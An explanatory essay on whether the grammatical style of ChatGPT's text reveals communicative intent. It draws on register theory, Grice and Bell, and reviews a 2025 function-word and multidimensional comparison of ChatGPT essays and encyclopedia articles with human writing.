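# Whether the style of AI text shows the presence or absence of communicative intent

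## Register, style and communicative intent

People change their language to suit the occasion and their audience. Suppose a woman misses a court hearing because her train breaks down. She might text her friends "ugh train died, missed the whole thing, gonna have to beg for a new date". To the judge she might write "I regret that the failure of my train prevented me from attending the hearing on 4 March, and I respectfully request a new date." Both messages report the same mishap and the same need in very different words. Does this difference show that the writer had a particular reader in mind?

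Nobody doubts that human writers think about their readers, but it is a real question whether large language models (LLMs) do. LLMs are programs trained on text to predict the next word or word piece, which enables them to write and converse. In 2025 a team of linguists compared the chatbot ChatGPT with human writers, treating such shifts in style as a proxy for communicative intent. Judging whether that proxy is sound requires some linguistics, to explain why language varies, and some philosophy, to explain what it is to mean something.

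### Register, idiolect and style

In their 2019 textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad define a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including the purposes people have in it. Text messages between friends form one register and letters to a court another. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as narrow as the methods sections of medical research articles. An idiolect is the set of language habits peculiar to one speaker or writer. "Style" ordinarily covers any habit of grammar and vocabulary, and most writing about AI text uses it that way. Biber and Conrad reserve it for choices that reflect the taste of an author or a period and serve no particular communicative purpose.

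Biber and Conrad explain register in terms of function. Certain words and structures are frequent in a register because they serve a purpose in its situation. Friends talking face to face address each other and mostly discuss their own lives, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and keeps her feelings out of the story, so her article has few of these and many more nouns. Both registers contain pronouns and nouns, but in different proportions. The situation shapes the language and not the reverse, since, as Biber and Conrad point out, people don't start conversations out of an urge to produce pronouns and questions.

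On this account, custom alone does not explain the proportions. Some features, such as the set opening and close of a letter, are largely conventional and may appear only once in a text. Biber and Conrad study these separately, as features of genre. If the woman begins her letter "Your Honour", she is following such a convention, but the lack of contractions throughout the letter is a matter of register.

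Style alone is not a reliable guide to a writer's purpose, because it also reflects other parts of the situation. *Linguistic Variation Across Texts* (Gracheva, 2023) reproduces the checklist that register analysts use: the participants and their relations, the channel, the time available for planning and revising, the setting, the purpose and the topic. The text to friends and the letter to the judge differ on nearly every item. Some of the difference in their style comes from typing the text on a phone at a station, and would remain whoever the reader was.

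Gracheva also compared how much register and the individual speaker affect grammar. The corpus held texts from 112 speakers in seven registers, including emails, text messages, academic essays and business memos. Register explained a large part of the variation in grammar, while age, gender and individual identity explained no additional variation. The age result is weak evidence because the age groups covered only 19 to 23. The result for individuals does not rule out idiolects, the distinctive ways individuals use language. Gracheva looked for patterns that serve a communicative function, whereas stylometry, the statistical study of style used mainly to identify authors, relies heavily on small habits with no obvious function.

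### Multidimensional analysis

Registers differ in the proportions of their grammatical features, so comparing them requires counting. In multidimensional analysis, Biber's method, researchers count many grammatical features in many texts and look for features that rise and fall together. The table below illustrates the steps with a small invented example. Its figures are occurrences per hundred words, except in the last column, which gives the result of the calculation explained below the table.

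| Text | "I" and "you" | Contractions | Nouns | Past-tense verbs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to friends | 15 | 6 | 15 | 2 | +3.8 |
| Email telling a cousin about the weekend | 9 | 6 | 21 | 8 | +1.4 |
| Letter to the judge | 7 | 0 | 23 | 8 | −1.4 |
| Notice of court rules | 1 | 0 | 29 | 2 | −3.8 |

Pronouns and contractions become less common from the top of the table to the bottom, while nouns become more common, so these features make up one dimension. Past-tense verbs belong to a separate dimension because they are common in the email and the letter, which both tell a story, and rare in the other two texts. A reader can see these patterns by eye in four texts, but with dozens of features and hundreds of texts, analysts use a statistical technique called factor analysis to find which features group together.

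To place a text on the dimension, the analyst first puts the counts on a common scale, because nouns are so frequent that they would otherwise dominate the score. The analyst subtracts the feature's average from each count and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts spread. The message to friends has 15 pronouns against an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 5, which gives (15 − 8)/5 = 1.4. Contractions give (6 − 3)/3 = 1, and nouns give (15 − 22)/5 = −1.4. The analyst then adds the features at one end of the dimension and subtracts those at the other, as in the online tutorial *Multi-Dimensional Analysis*, which gives 1.4 + 1 − (−1.4) = 3.8. A register's position is the average score of all its texts.

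Biber's 1988 study counted 67 features in 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English. Biber and Egbert (2024) review its results in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*. Texts score high on the main dimension if they have many first- and second-person pronouns, contractions, questions, present-tense verbs and hedges, and low if they have many nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives. Face-to-face conversation scored about 35, personal letters about 20 and academic prose about −15, with official documents lower still. Register accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in scores. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used the same 67 features to compare LLM text with human text.

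After a computer has counted the features, a linguist has to interpret each dimension. Biber named this one "involved versus informational production". He assumes, as he explains in the chapter *Textual dimensions in speech and writing*, that features that keep occurring together share an underlying communicative function. This is easy to accept for pronouns and questions, which people use to interact with each other. It is harder to accept for contractions, which Biber and Egbert link to the pressure of producing language in real time. They think the dimension combines the speaker's purpose with the conditions of production. A text's position on the dimension can therefore change without any change in what the writer is trying to achieve.

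### Grice on meaning something

A feature can serve a function that its user never thinks about, so function does not amount to intention. The best-known account of what speakers intend when they communicate is the philosopher Paul Grice's. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) first distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but here the conductor means something by ringing and may be wrong. Grice wanted to explain what it is for a person to mean something in this second sense.

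His answer was a particular kind of intention. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* has a speaker called Anne say "I know where the keys are". A teaching handout, the University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning*, divides Grice's final definition into three clauses, which for Anne come out like this:

1. Anne intends her hearer to believe that she knows where the keys are.
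2. She intends the hearer to recognise that she intends this.
3. She intends the hearer to arrive at the belief by means of that recognition.

Grice added the later clauses to exclude cases that satisfied the earlier ones. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B satisfies clause 1. But he has not told the detective anything, and clause 2 excludes him because he doesn't want the detective to recognize his intention. Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, satisfies clauses 1 and 2 because he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever Herod intended, which is why Grice needed clause 3. He made the same point by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X will make Mr X suspicious even if he finds it by accident, but a drawing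 will do so only if Mr X takes the artist to be informing him rather than just doodling.

The intended effect need not be a belief. A policeman means something when he stops a car by waving, but not when he stops it by standing in the road. However, Grice required that recognising the intention give the audience a reason to respond. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a request to blush, the grunt would still mean nothing, because recognising the request would cause the blush without giving him a reason for it.

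Grice did not want to fill talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought speakers rarely had explicit plans, comparatively speaking. When there is no explicit plan, people judge a speaker's intention much as they judge other intentions. They presume that speakers intend what their words normally convey, and they use the context to settle any doubt. If a man calls for a pump at a fire, for example, they assume he does not want a bicycle pump. Ordinary behaviour can therefore be good evidence of intention, but the speakers in Grice's examples are always people who already have purposes. Philosophers disagree about whether an LLM can have communicative intentions at all, and Stone and Stojnić (2026) review this dispute in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*.

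### Bell's audience design

Grice's definition does not cover style. In *Language style as audience design* (1984), the sociolinguist Allan Bell argued that a speaker's style varies from occasion to occasion mainly because of the audience. He called this audience design.

Bell recounts in *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics* that the idea grew out of his research on radio news in New Zealand. Four newscasters each read the news on two stations, National Radio, whose audience had higher status, and a local community station. Both stations belonged to the same organisation and used the same studios. Bell counted how often each newscaster made the "t" in words such as "writer" sound like the "d" in "rider", which in New Zealand broadcasting is a sign of informality and American influence. All four shifted considerably from one station to the other. Since the newscaster, the studio and the kind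 of news were the same, Bell saw the audience as the only plausible explanation.

Bell also ranked the people within an audience. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. An auditor is an accepted member of the group whom the speaker is not addressing, and an overhearer is someone the speaker knows is in earshot but who has no part in the conversation. An eavesdropper is unknown to the speaker and so cannot affect style. Bell predicted that an audience member's effect on style would shrink with each step away from the speaker. In one of his cases, a speaker of Hawaiian creole recorded by the linguist Derek Bickerton shifted markedly towards standard English when he addressed the researcher, and only half as much when the researcher was present but not addressed.

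Speakers may adapt to the sounds they hear from a listener or to their idea of who the listener is. In a Cardiff travel agency, Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant talking with clients of many occupations. Bell calculated that her pronunciation moved, on average, about 55 per cent of the way towards that of clients from lower occupational classes than her own. She may have been adapting in either way. An experiment by Leslie Beebe, which Bell cites, separates the two. Thai speakers talked to two socially similar native speakers of standard Thai, one ethnically Thai and the other ethnically Chinese. They used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the Chinese addressee, and so moved away from the speech they were hearing. Bell's explanation is that they were fitting their speech to a mistaken assumption about how such a person would talk.

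Coupland later criticised audience design at length, and Bell has accepted some of the criticisms. One is that ruling out other explanations is a weak way to prove the audience's influence. Bell himself describes shop and hotel staff who settle into a house style suited to the usual customer, and the newscasters could do the same for each station without considering who was listening that evening. Coupland also objected that Bell had conflated speaking *for* an audience, which requires an aim, with speaking *in response to* one, which requires only a cause.

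### Three senses of "intent"

The word "intent" can cause the same confusion. Someone who says that a change of style shows intent might mean that the writer is sensitive to context, has a representation of the audience, or aims to affect that audience. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Sensitivity to context means only that language varies with the circumstances. A man who picks up his companion's accent without noticing shows it, as does a newscaster who reads in the house style out of habit. Comparing texts from different situations, as register studies do, is enough to detect it.

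A representation of the audience is a speaker's information about the hearer that affects the wording. Beebe's experiment is good evidence that speakers have one, because their vowels depended on what they assumed about the addressee, not on what they heard. It does not show that they wanted anything from the addressee, because they may have changed their vowels by association, without aiming at any result.

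Speakers aim to affect their audience when they choose words to produce some result in the hearer. The woman wants a new hearing date, and she writes the formal letter to get it. An aim is easiest to see when the first attempt fails. If the court replies that it cannot tell which hearing she missed, she will write again and give the case number. Grice's communicative intention is narrower, since the speaker must also want the audience to recognise the aim and to respond because they recognise it. The man with the handkerchief has an idea of what the detective is like and a definite aim, but he communicates nothing in Grice's sense.

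A speaker can also intend to communicate something without changing style to suit the listener. Someone who shouts "Fire!" uses the same word to a judge as to a friend.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM writes by repeated prediction. It takes the text so far, split into words and parts of words, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next piece in an enormous body of text. A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text. Given "Write a letter to a judge asking for a new hearing date", it may produce the letter or more questions, as if from an exercise sheet, since both are plausible continuations. Nieth and colleagues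 left base models out of their comparison because such models tend not to follow instructions.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, as chatbots do. This training often uses human feedback. Stone and Stojnić describe how developers build a model of which outputs human raters prefer, then tune the chatbot towards such outputs. A chatbot's style therefore has at least two sources, the text it learned to continue and the answers its raters liked.

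Both base and instruction-tuned models are sensitive to context by design, because any word in the prompt can change the probabilities of what follows. For example, "gonna" becomes less likely after "Your Honour". This doesn't settle whether a model also represents the judge or aims at anything, since a program might predict a letter-writer's next word with or without doing either.

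## The 2025 experiment with student essays and Wikipedia articles

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much ChatGPT's style changes between registers. They asked it for student essays and encyclopedia articles, and compared these with essays and articles by people. The human essays differed sharply in grammar from the human articles. ChatGPT's essays and articles differed less, and with one wording of the request the main test found no difference between them. Their explanation was that ChatGPT has no communicative needs of its own and cannot read the needs of its readers.

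The five linguists looked for intent in grammar because people choose their wording to convey what they mean, so the form of a text reflects its writer's purposes. When two sets of texts use common grammatical words at different rates, the cause is generally a difference of register. A writer whose grammar shifts from one register to another is therefore responding to what each situation demands. The linguists wrote that "register variation is a proxy for communicative intent", and that if an LLM could adapt only a little, this would amount to proof that it uses language more mechanically than people do. That inference is open to dispute, but readers can judge the measurements without relying on it.

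### The texts and the prompts

The human texts were 50 student essays and the opening paragraphs of 50 Wikipedia articles. The essays came from *LOCNESS*, a UCLouvain collection of about 324,000 words by British and American students. The publication usually cited for the collection dates from 1998, so the students wrote without chatbots. Each essay was written by one college student who was a native speaker of English. Wikipedia articles usually have several authors.

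In November 2023 the team sent its requests to ChatGPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface, with the default settings. For every human text, ChatGPT wrote two texts on the same topic, each from a differently worded prompt. One prompt set no length and the other asked for 1,000 words.

| Texts (50 of each) | Prompt, followed by the topic | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays | none | 1,221 |
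| Human Wikipedia openings | none | 1,187 |
| ChatGPT essays, open length | "Write a college argumentative essay on" | about 620 |
| ChatGPT articles, open length | "Write a Wikipedia article on" | 725 |
| ChatGPT essays, 1,000 words | "Pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay on" | 824 |
| ChatGPT articles, 1,000 words | "Write a 1,000-word encyclopedia page on" | 1,023 |

The paper reports an average of 920 words for the open-length essays, but its total of 30,990 words for those 50 texts comes to about 620 each. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it fits the paper's average of 672 words for all open-length texts.

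Word frequencies are unreliable in short texts, and 672 words is close to the least that researchers can comfortably use for stylometry. The team therefore wrote the 1,000-word prompts and treats the answers to them as its main evidence. The team says that only the wording of the request changed, but the new prompts also dropped the word "argumentative", replaced "Wikipedia article" with "encyclopedia page" and told ChatGPT to pretend to be a student. If the two sets of answers differ, we can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

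### How function-word analysis works

The main analysis used only function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not", rather than content words such as "water" or "ethical". Researchers who study disputed authorship rely on function words because they are frequent in any text and depend little on its topic.

*Who Wrote the 15th Book of Oz?* (Binongo, 2003) uses function words to investigate a book's disputed authorship. L. Frank Baum wrote the first 14 Oz books. The fifteenth came out in 1921, after his death, with his name on the cover, though most scholars now credit it to his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson. Binongo counted the 50 most frequent function words in blocks of 5,000 words from both writers' books. Thompson used "up", "down", "over" and "back" about twice as often as Baum, who preferred "which", "that" and negative words like "not". The disputed book's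 use of function words was clearly closer to Thompson's.

Dentella and colleagues ranked all the words in their collection by frequency and took the top 27, every one of them a function word. Each occurred at least twice per thousand words on average. Further down the list content words began to appear, starting with "life" in thirtieth place. The team then applied principal component analysis, the technique Binongo had used, which reduces many counts to a few dimensions. It resembles the factor analysis behind Biber's dimensions, and works like this:

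1. For each text, count how often each of the 27 words occurs per thousand words. Put the counts on a common scale, as in multidimensional analysis.
2. For each pair of words, calculate how closely their frequencies rise and fall together across the texts.
3. Find the weighted sum of the 27 counts on which the texts differ most. This sum is the first dimension, and the weight of each word is its loading. The second dimension is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation.
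4. Give every text a score on each dimension, and only then look at which texts are essays, which are articles and who wrote them.

On the first dimension, "not" had a loading of 0.36 and "and" a loading of −0.36. A text that uses "not" one standard deviation more than average, "and" one standard deviation less, and the other 25 words at exactly the average rate would score 0.36 × 1 + (−0.36) × (−1) = 0.72. Because the calculation doesn't use information about authors or registers, two groups of texts will separate on a dimension only if their difference is among the largest patterns in the counts.

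The same method can also separate texts by a single author. Binongo mentions an earlier study in which it split Oscar Wilde's plays from his essays. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, goes further and argues that differences between authors are themselves differences of register. Grieve, who also co-wrote the ChatGPT study, analysed 130 newspaper columns each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two British conservatives of similar age and education who wrote for the *Daily Telegraph*. On the first dimension of a function-word analysis, 95 per cent of Hague's columns fell on one side and 92 per cent of Moore's on the other.

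Grieve then ran a multidimensional analysis on the same columns. Its first dimension ordered them in nearly the same way (the absolute correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90) and was easier to interpret. Moore tells more stories, with past-tense verbs and "he" and "she", while Hague writes more exposition, with long noun phrases, even though both were giving opinions to the same readers. The ChatGPT study depends on this result when it treats differences in function words as signs of register. Two columnists are little evidence for such a general claim, and Grieve presents it as a hypothesis that needs more research.

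### Function words in the essays and articles

With the 1,000-word prompts, human texts mostly scored above zero on the first dimension and ChatGPT's mostly below. Human essays scored highest. The words that raised a text's score most were "not", "that", "be", "this", "is" and "they". The only word that strongly lowered it was "and".

To compare essays with articles, the authors used a test based on ranks. Its result, W, is the number of pairs, each made of one essay and one article, in which the essay has the higher score. Fifty essays and 50 articles make 2,500 pairs. If the two groups do not differ, the essay should score higher in about half of them. Dividing each printed W by 2,500 gives these percentages:

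| Texts | First dimension: essay scores higher | Second dimension: article scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Human, analysed with the 1,000-word ChatGPT texts | 98% | 92% |
| ChatGPT, 1,000-word prompts | 52% | 60% |
| Human, analysed with the open-length ChatGPT texts | 98% | 94% |
| ChatGPT, open-length prompts | 93% | 59% |

The human texts have two rows because the team ran a separate analysis for each set of prompts, which changes the loadings slightly.

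On the first dimension, with the 1,000-word prompts, the difference between human essays and human Wikipedia entries is too large to attribute to chance (p < .001). Chance could easily explain the difference between ChatGPT's essays and its encyclopedia pages (p = .697, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this big would appear about 70 per cent of the time). By this measure, ChatGPT wrote both in the same style, which was closer to human Wikipedia entries than to human essays.

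With the open-length prompts, ChatGPT's essays instead scored higher than its articles in 93 per cent of pairs (p below .001), a difference in the same direction as the human one and nearly as consistent. W reflects only which text scores higher, not by how much, so a consistent difference can still be small. ChatGPT's essays scored close to the human Wikipedia entries, and its articles were even further from the human essays.

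Dentella and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT still varied its style less than humans did. The evidence is stronger on the second dimension, where "the", "of", "as", "from" and "in" are associated with the encyclopedia end of the scale. Human articles scored higher than human essays in more than nine pairs out of ten, while ChatGPT's articles scored higher than its essays in about six out of ten with either set of prompts. For the 1,000-word texts, ChatGPT's difference was a weak trend (p = .085). For the open-length texts, the paper reports a significant difference (W = 1014, p = .032), but a W of 1014 corresponds to a p of about .10. One of these two figures must be wrong. If it is the p-value, neither set of prompts produced a reliable difference on this dimension.

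A third analysis pooled all 300 texts. ChatGPT's texts were close together whichever prompt had produced them, while the human essays were well apart from the human articles.

ChatGPT's texts varied within each register, although the two registers did not differ clearly from each other. The researchers measured the spread within each group as the range covering the middle half of the scores. On the first dimension, the ChatGPT groups had somewhat smaller spreads than the human ones, at about 1.2 and 1.3 against 1.5 and 1.6. On the second, ChatGPT's essays had the widest spread of any group, at 2.1 against 1.6 for the human essays. The researchers had not expected this, since the human texts had many authors and the others came from one program.

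### A noun-heavy style

Function words show that the texts differ but give little idea of what they are like to read, so the team also carried out a multidimensional analysis of the human texts and the 1,000-word ChatGPT texts. Of Biber's 67 features, they kept the 20 that occurred at least five times per thousand words. They calculated new dimensions instead of using Biber's from 1988, and settled on three that together account for about half the variation. The numbers in the table are loadings.

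| Dimension | Features at one end | Features at the other end | Position of the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Density of information | Verbs of thinking and feeling (.66), infinitives (.63), present tense (.62), "this" and "that" (.60) | Nouns (−.93), adjectives before a noun (−.52) | Human essays towards the verbs; human articles and all ChatGPT texts towards the nouns |
| 2. People and ChatGPT | Adverbs (.59), passives (.54) | Nominalisations (−.88), phrases joined by "and" (−.68) | Human texts towards the adverbs; ChatGPT texts towards the nominalisations |
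| 3. Narration | Present tense (.51) | Past tense (−.97), third-person pronouns (−.31) | Human texts widely spread; ChatGPT texts bunched away from the past tense |

The first and third dimensions are familiar from earlier research on registers. On the first, ChatGPT's essays are close to the encyclopedia articles, so the difference between the two registers in human writing largely disappears. On the third, ChatGPT's writing is non-narrative in both registers.

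The second dimension has no regular counterpart in earlier work. It separates ChatGPT's texts from people's, but shows little difference between registers within either group. Half of the texts came from ChatGPT, so any consistent feature of its writing could produce a separate dimension. Here, ChatGPT relied on nominalisations, which are nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "education" from "educate", and linked words and phrases with "and". The phrase "the ethical and legal implications of public education" has both features. This explains why "and" was the only function word that ChatGPT used more than people did. Most other function words belong to clauses, and ChatGPT put more of its content into noun phrases. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that later models, including GPT-4o, also rely on nominalisations.

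A word count shows the same habit. The 50 most frequent words in the human texts included two content words, "people" in 32nd place and "other" in 40th. Grieve's newspaper columns also had two, "people" and "EU". ChatGPT's top 50 had 18, starting with "ethical" in 19th place and including "legal", "challenges", "cultural", "impact" and "society". ChatGPT wrote on the same topics as the human writers, so subject matter cannot explain the gap.

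The multidimensional analysis and the word count covered only answers to the 1,000-word prompts, which had produced no register difference on the main function-word dimension. ChatGPT's open-length essays, which did differ from its articles, might have been closer to the students' essays on these measures too, but the paper does not test this.

### The authors' explanations

Dentella and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which concerns communication. They argue that a human writer decides how densely to pack information by considering how readers will take it. For example, a student who expects to lose the reader can spread an idea over several clauses. On their account, ChatGPT cannot make this judgement because it is an artificial agent that has no communicative needs and cannot recognise those of other people.

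In support of this, they point out that developers do not generally train LLMs to write across a range of registers, and that the tested model was trained on too little of the sociable, interactive language in which conveying detailed information is not the main purpose. This claim is more modest than the one about needs, and it leads to a different prediction. If the flat style comes from the mix of training text, a better mix should make it more varied, whether or not the model has any needs. They seem to accept this, since they expect that training aimed at register would reduce the differences they found.

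The other explanation is about grammar. ChatGPT's texts contain relatively few past-tense verbs, adverbs and passives, and the authors link this to the part of sentence structure that carries tense, aspect (whether an action is complete or under way) and mood. They argue that this part ties a sentence to the world. The word "snow" is neither true nor false, but "snow was falling in Nebraska on January 1, 2023" is one or the other. Because LLMs are unreliable about truth, the authors are not surprised that ChatGPT makes little use of the grammar that would expose this weakness. They note that children master this part of grammar last and that some kinds of brain damage impair it early. They suggest that it may reflect a way of thinking unique to humans.

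The measurements support only part of this. They show a shortage of past tense, but the 20 features also included the perfect aspect ("has fallen") and modal verbs of possibility ("might fall"), and neither is among the main loadings on any of the three dimensions. A noun-heavy style can also make claims, since human Wikipedia entries are noun-heavy too and consist almost entirely of statements a reader could check.

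Dentella and colleagues' result seems to contradict a 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which people who chatted with GPT-4 took it for a human 54 per cent of the time. Dentella and colleagues reply that Jones and Bergen had tried out many prompts, kept the best and told the model to use slang and make spelling mistakes. They call this "stimulus-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result. They did not test their own prompts this way. They think that a model's need for detailed orders to change its style supports what Alan Turing called Lady Lovelace's Objection, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

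This is a fair point about prompts that supply the slang, but it applies less well to the authors' own results. They write that ChatGPT needs "careful and explicit prompting" before its style responds to context, yet the first wording they tried, "Write a college argumentative essay on", was enough to produce a clear difference on the first dimension.

### One retired model and two registers

The team tested one model with two sets of prompts and does not claim that the results fully generalise to all LLMs. The model, ChatGPT-3.5, was chosen as representative of the best available in November 2023 and is now several generations old. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models due for retirement, gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 chat models. By November 2026, almost all the replacements OpenAI recommended for its ageing text models were from the GPT-6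 series. Researchers can still reanalyse the texts, which the team put online with its code, but they can no longer put new prompts to the same model through OpenAI's standard service.

The choice of registers may also have affected the outcome. Student essays and encyclopedia entries are both expository prose for readers the writer does not know, and the authors acknowledge that the boundary between them is subtle, which may make adapting harder. Results may differ for other registers. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts*, a multidimensional study of journal articles and textbooks in biology and history, reports mixed results on how well ChatGPT's texts match human ones.

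Some of the traits that marked ChatGPT in this experiment may be specific to its generation of models. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, ran a principal component analysis on texts about health misinformation from 12 models. The first dimension separated the 2024 models from all but one of the 2026 models, with GPT-3.5 at the far end of the older side. "And" was typical of the older models, while "not", "is" and "they" were typical of the newer ones. In the 2025 experiment, "and" had marked ChatGPT's texts, and the other three words had marked the students' essays.

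## Whether the inference from register variation to intent is sound

The 2025 experiment measured grammar, but Dentella and colleagues drew a conclusion about what ChatGPT lacks. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. The form of language varies with meaning, because people choose words and grammar to convey what they mean.
2. Register variation therefore shows that a writer is sensitive to context and intends to convey something.
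3. When two sets of texts use function words at different rates, the difference generally reflects register.
4. ChatGPT's style differed less between essays and encyclopedia articles than people's did.
5. So ChatGPT has little or no communicative intent.

Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth doesn't follow. The first four support inferring intent from varied style, but the fifth infers a lack of intent from uniform style. That inference needs a further premise, that a writer with communicative intent would vary its style. Varied style could be a sign of intent even if some writers with intent write in a uniform style.

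Less register variation also doesn't imply a complete lack of communicative intent. According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT can successfully adapt its style to the register, though less than people do. If register variation is a proxy for intent, some variation should count as some intent. A smaller amount could at most show that ChatGPT has less intent than the human writers, yet the discussion denies that it has any communicative needs.

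### Form, meaning and Grieve's thesis

Some words differ in form but not in meaning. An American says "trunk" where a Briton says "boot", and the choice shows where the speaker comes from, not what they are trying to do. If function words varied in this way, we could infer nothing about purpose from differences in their use between two sets of texts. The argument therefore depends on Grieve's thesis that stylometry detects register and not dialect.

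Grieve disputes the assumption, held by many authorship analysts, that stylometry detects each person's private dialect. The analysts reasoned that because dialects narrow from nations to regions to neighbourhoods, each person should have one too. Grieve objects that dialect research compares different ways of saying the same thing. A dialectologist counts "swam" as a share of all the uses of "swam" and "swimmed". Stylometrists count "of" as a share of all the words in a text, most of which are not alternatives to "of", so the rate depends on what people are saying and in what situation. Grieve adds that Bernard Bloch, who introduced the term "idiolect" in 1948, defined it as one speaker's possible utterances at one time *to one other speaker*, so the original definition already included the audience.

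The evidence from the two *Telegraph* columnists mostly fits the thesis, but some details do not. Moore used "which" as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague only 9 times, a difference that Grieve concedes may be due to dialect. Moore also used more nouns, although nouns are normally more common in expository writing like Hague's. The dimension that separated the two men accounted for only 9.2 per cent of the variation in their grammar.

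*Linguistic variation within registers* (2023) also supports the general idea. It reports four case studies in which language corresponded to the situation even within a single register. But why individuals differ is an open enough question that Nini offers a separate theory of it in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*.

If the thesis is right, it creates a difficulty for the argument about ChatGPT. Grieve explains the columnists' styles by "personal differences in the meanings they wished to express". ChatGPT's texts also differed consistently from people's, so the same reasoning would suggest that ChatGPT wished to express something different from the students. Dentella and colleagues don't conclude this, and explain the noun-heavy style partly by the text ChatGPT learned from. But if training can produce a difference in style without any wish to express something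 different, it can also produce a similarity in style when such a wish is present.

### From varied style to the presence of intent

Register theory explains people's grammar by the purposes they are already known to have. Grieve knew that columnists like Hague have opinions, and this helped him make sense of Hague's function words. He did not infer the opinions from the words. The theory was never a test of whether a writer has any purposes.

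A defender of the inference can fairly reply that we often infer causes from their effects, as when a doctor diagnoses measles from spots. But such an inference is only as good as the grounds for ruling out other causes, and register variation in LLM text has an obvious possible cause besides intent. LLMs learned from essays and encyclopedia articles by people with purposes, and a program that predicts such texts well will reproduce many of the differences between them whether or not it has purposes too.

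Philosophers have addressed the same problem for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that when an animal behaves as if in pain, nobody supposes that it learned the behaviour by imitating creatures in pain. A language model, however, did acquire its behaviour by imitation. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that grimace under pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A person's grimace is a good sign of pain, but the robot's is no sign of it, because designers programmed the robot to grimace. Birch's general rule is that a set of markers counts as evidence of a trait only if the markers are much likelier with the trait than without it. The same rule applies to communicative intent.

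The opposing worry is that "it's only imitation" can be used to dismiss any evidence. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro objects to critics who concede that a machine performs well and then relabel the performance so that it cannot count. One of his tests is whether the critic would apply the same standard to people. Students learn to write essays by reading essays, and we don't discount their work for that reason. Another test is whether the critic can name in advance a result that would change their mind.

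Dentella and colleagues do moderately well on that second test. They chose a measure that anyone can repeat, and they treat register variation as the thing to look for. But they discount variation that comes from precise instructions, and they don't specify how precise the instructions must be for the variation not to count.

Students' imitation of styles doesn't undermine the conclusion that they have aims, because there is so much other evidence of what they want. A student asks for an extension, argues about her mark and rewrites the paragraph that confused her tutor. If we had only one essay and one encyclopedia article from her, the difference in their function words would be weak evidence that she had aims. A chatbot's varied style is equally weak evidence unless something else supports it.

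### From uniform style to the absence of intent

The experiment's results weaken this direction of the argument, because the wording of the request determined whether ChatGPT's essays and articles differed on the main dimension. The model was the same both times, and it is implausible that it had intentions when told "Write a college argumentative essay" but not when told "Pretend to be a college student."

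Dentella and colleagues answer that ChatGPT varied less than people with either wording. One could add that wording affects people too, since a student who hears the word "argumentative" will probably argue more. But anyone who says this concedes the point at issue, because if an unhelpful question can hide what a student can do, it can also hide what a model can do.

Cognitive scientists separate competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. For example, a child may fail a test of reasoning about other minds because she misunderstands the question (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to LLMs almost entirely when the models succeed. These researchers warn that a model's success may not reflect competence,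 but they take its failures at face value.

Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

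The essay comparison was similarly lopsided. College students have had years of lessons in what a marker expects from an essay, while ChatGPT had only a one-line prompt that specified the kind of text but no reader or purpose.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that anyone who blames a failure on performance rather than competence needs independent evidence, since otherwise the excuse could protect any theory from any result. In this case there is some evidence, because a change of wording brought out more variation. That supports the claim that ChatGPT could vary its register more than the main test suggested, but not the claim that it had intentions all along.

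A speaker can also have many intentions and very few registers. A tourist who knows thirty words of Italian will ask a policeman and a child for the station in the same way. Dentella and colleagues inadvertently supply two more examples when they mention the young children and people with brain damage who have trouble with the grammar of tense and mood. A two-year-old who says "more juice" to both her mother and her doctor is still asking each of them for juice.

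The best answer to this is that ChatGPT, unlike the two-year-old, has other forms available. It can write slang or legal prose on request, so a small repertoire cannot explain its uniform style, which makes that style more puzzling than the child's. But people with a wide repertoire sometimes use only part of it. A civil servant may answer every letter in the same plain English because the department requires it. Similarly, if the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training preferred one all-purpose style, ChatGPT might write that way whether or not it has communicative intent.

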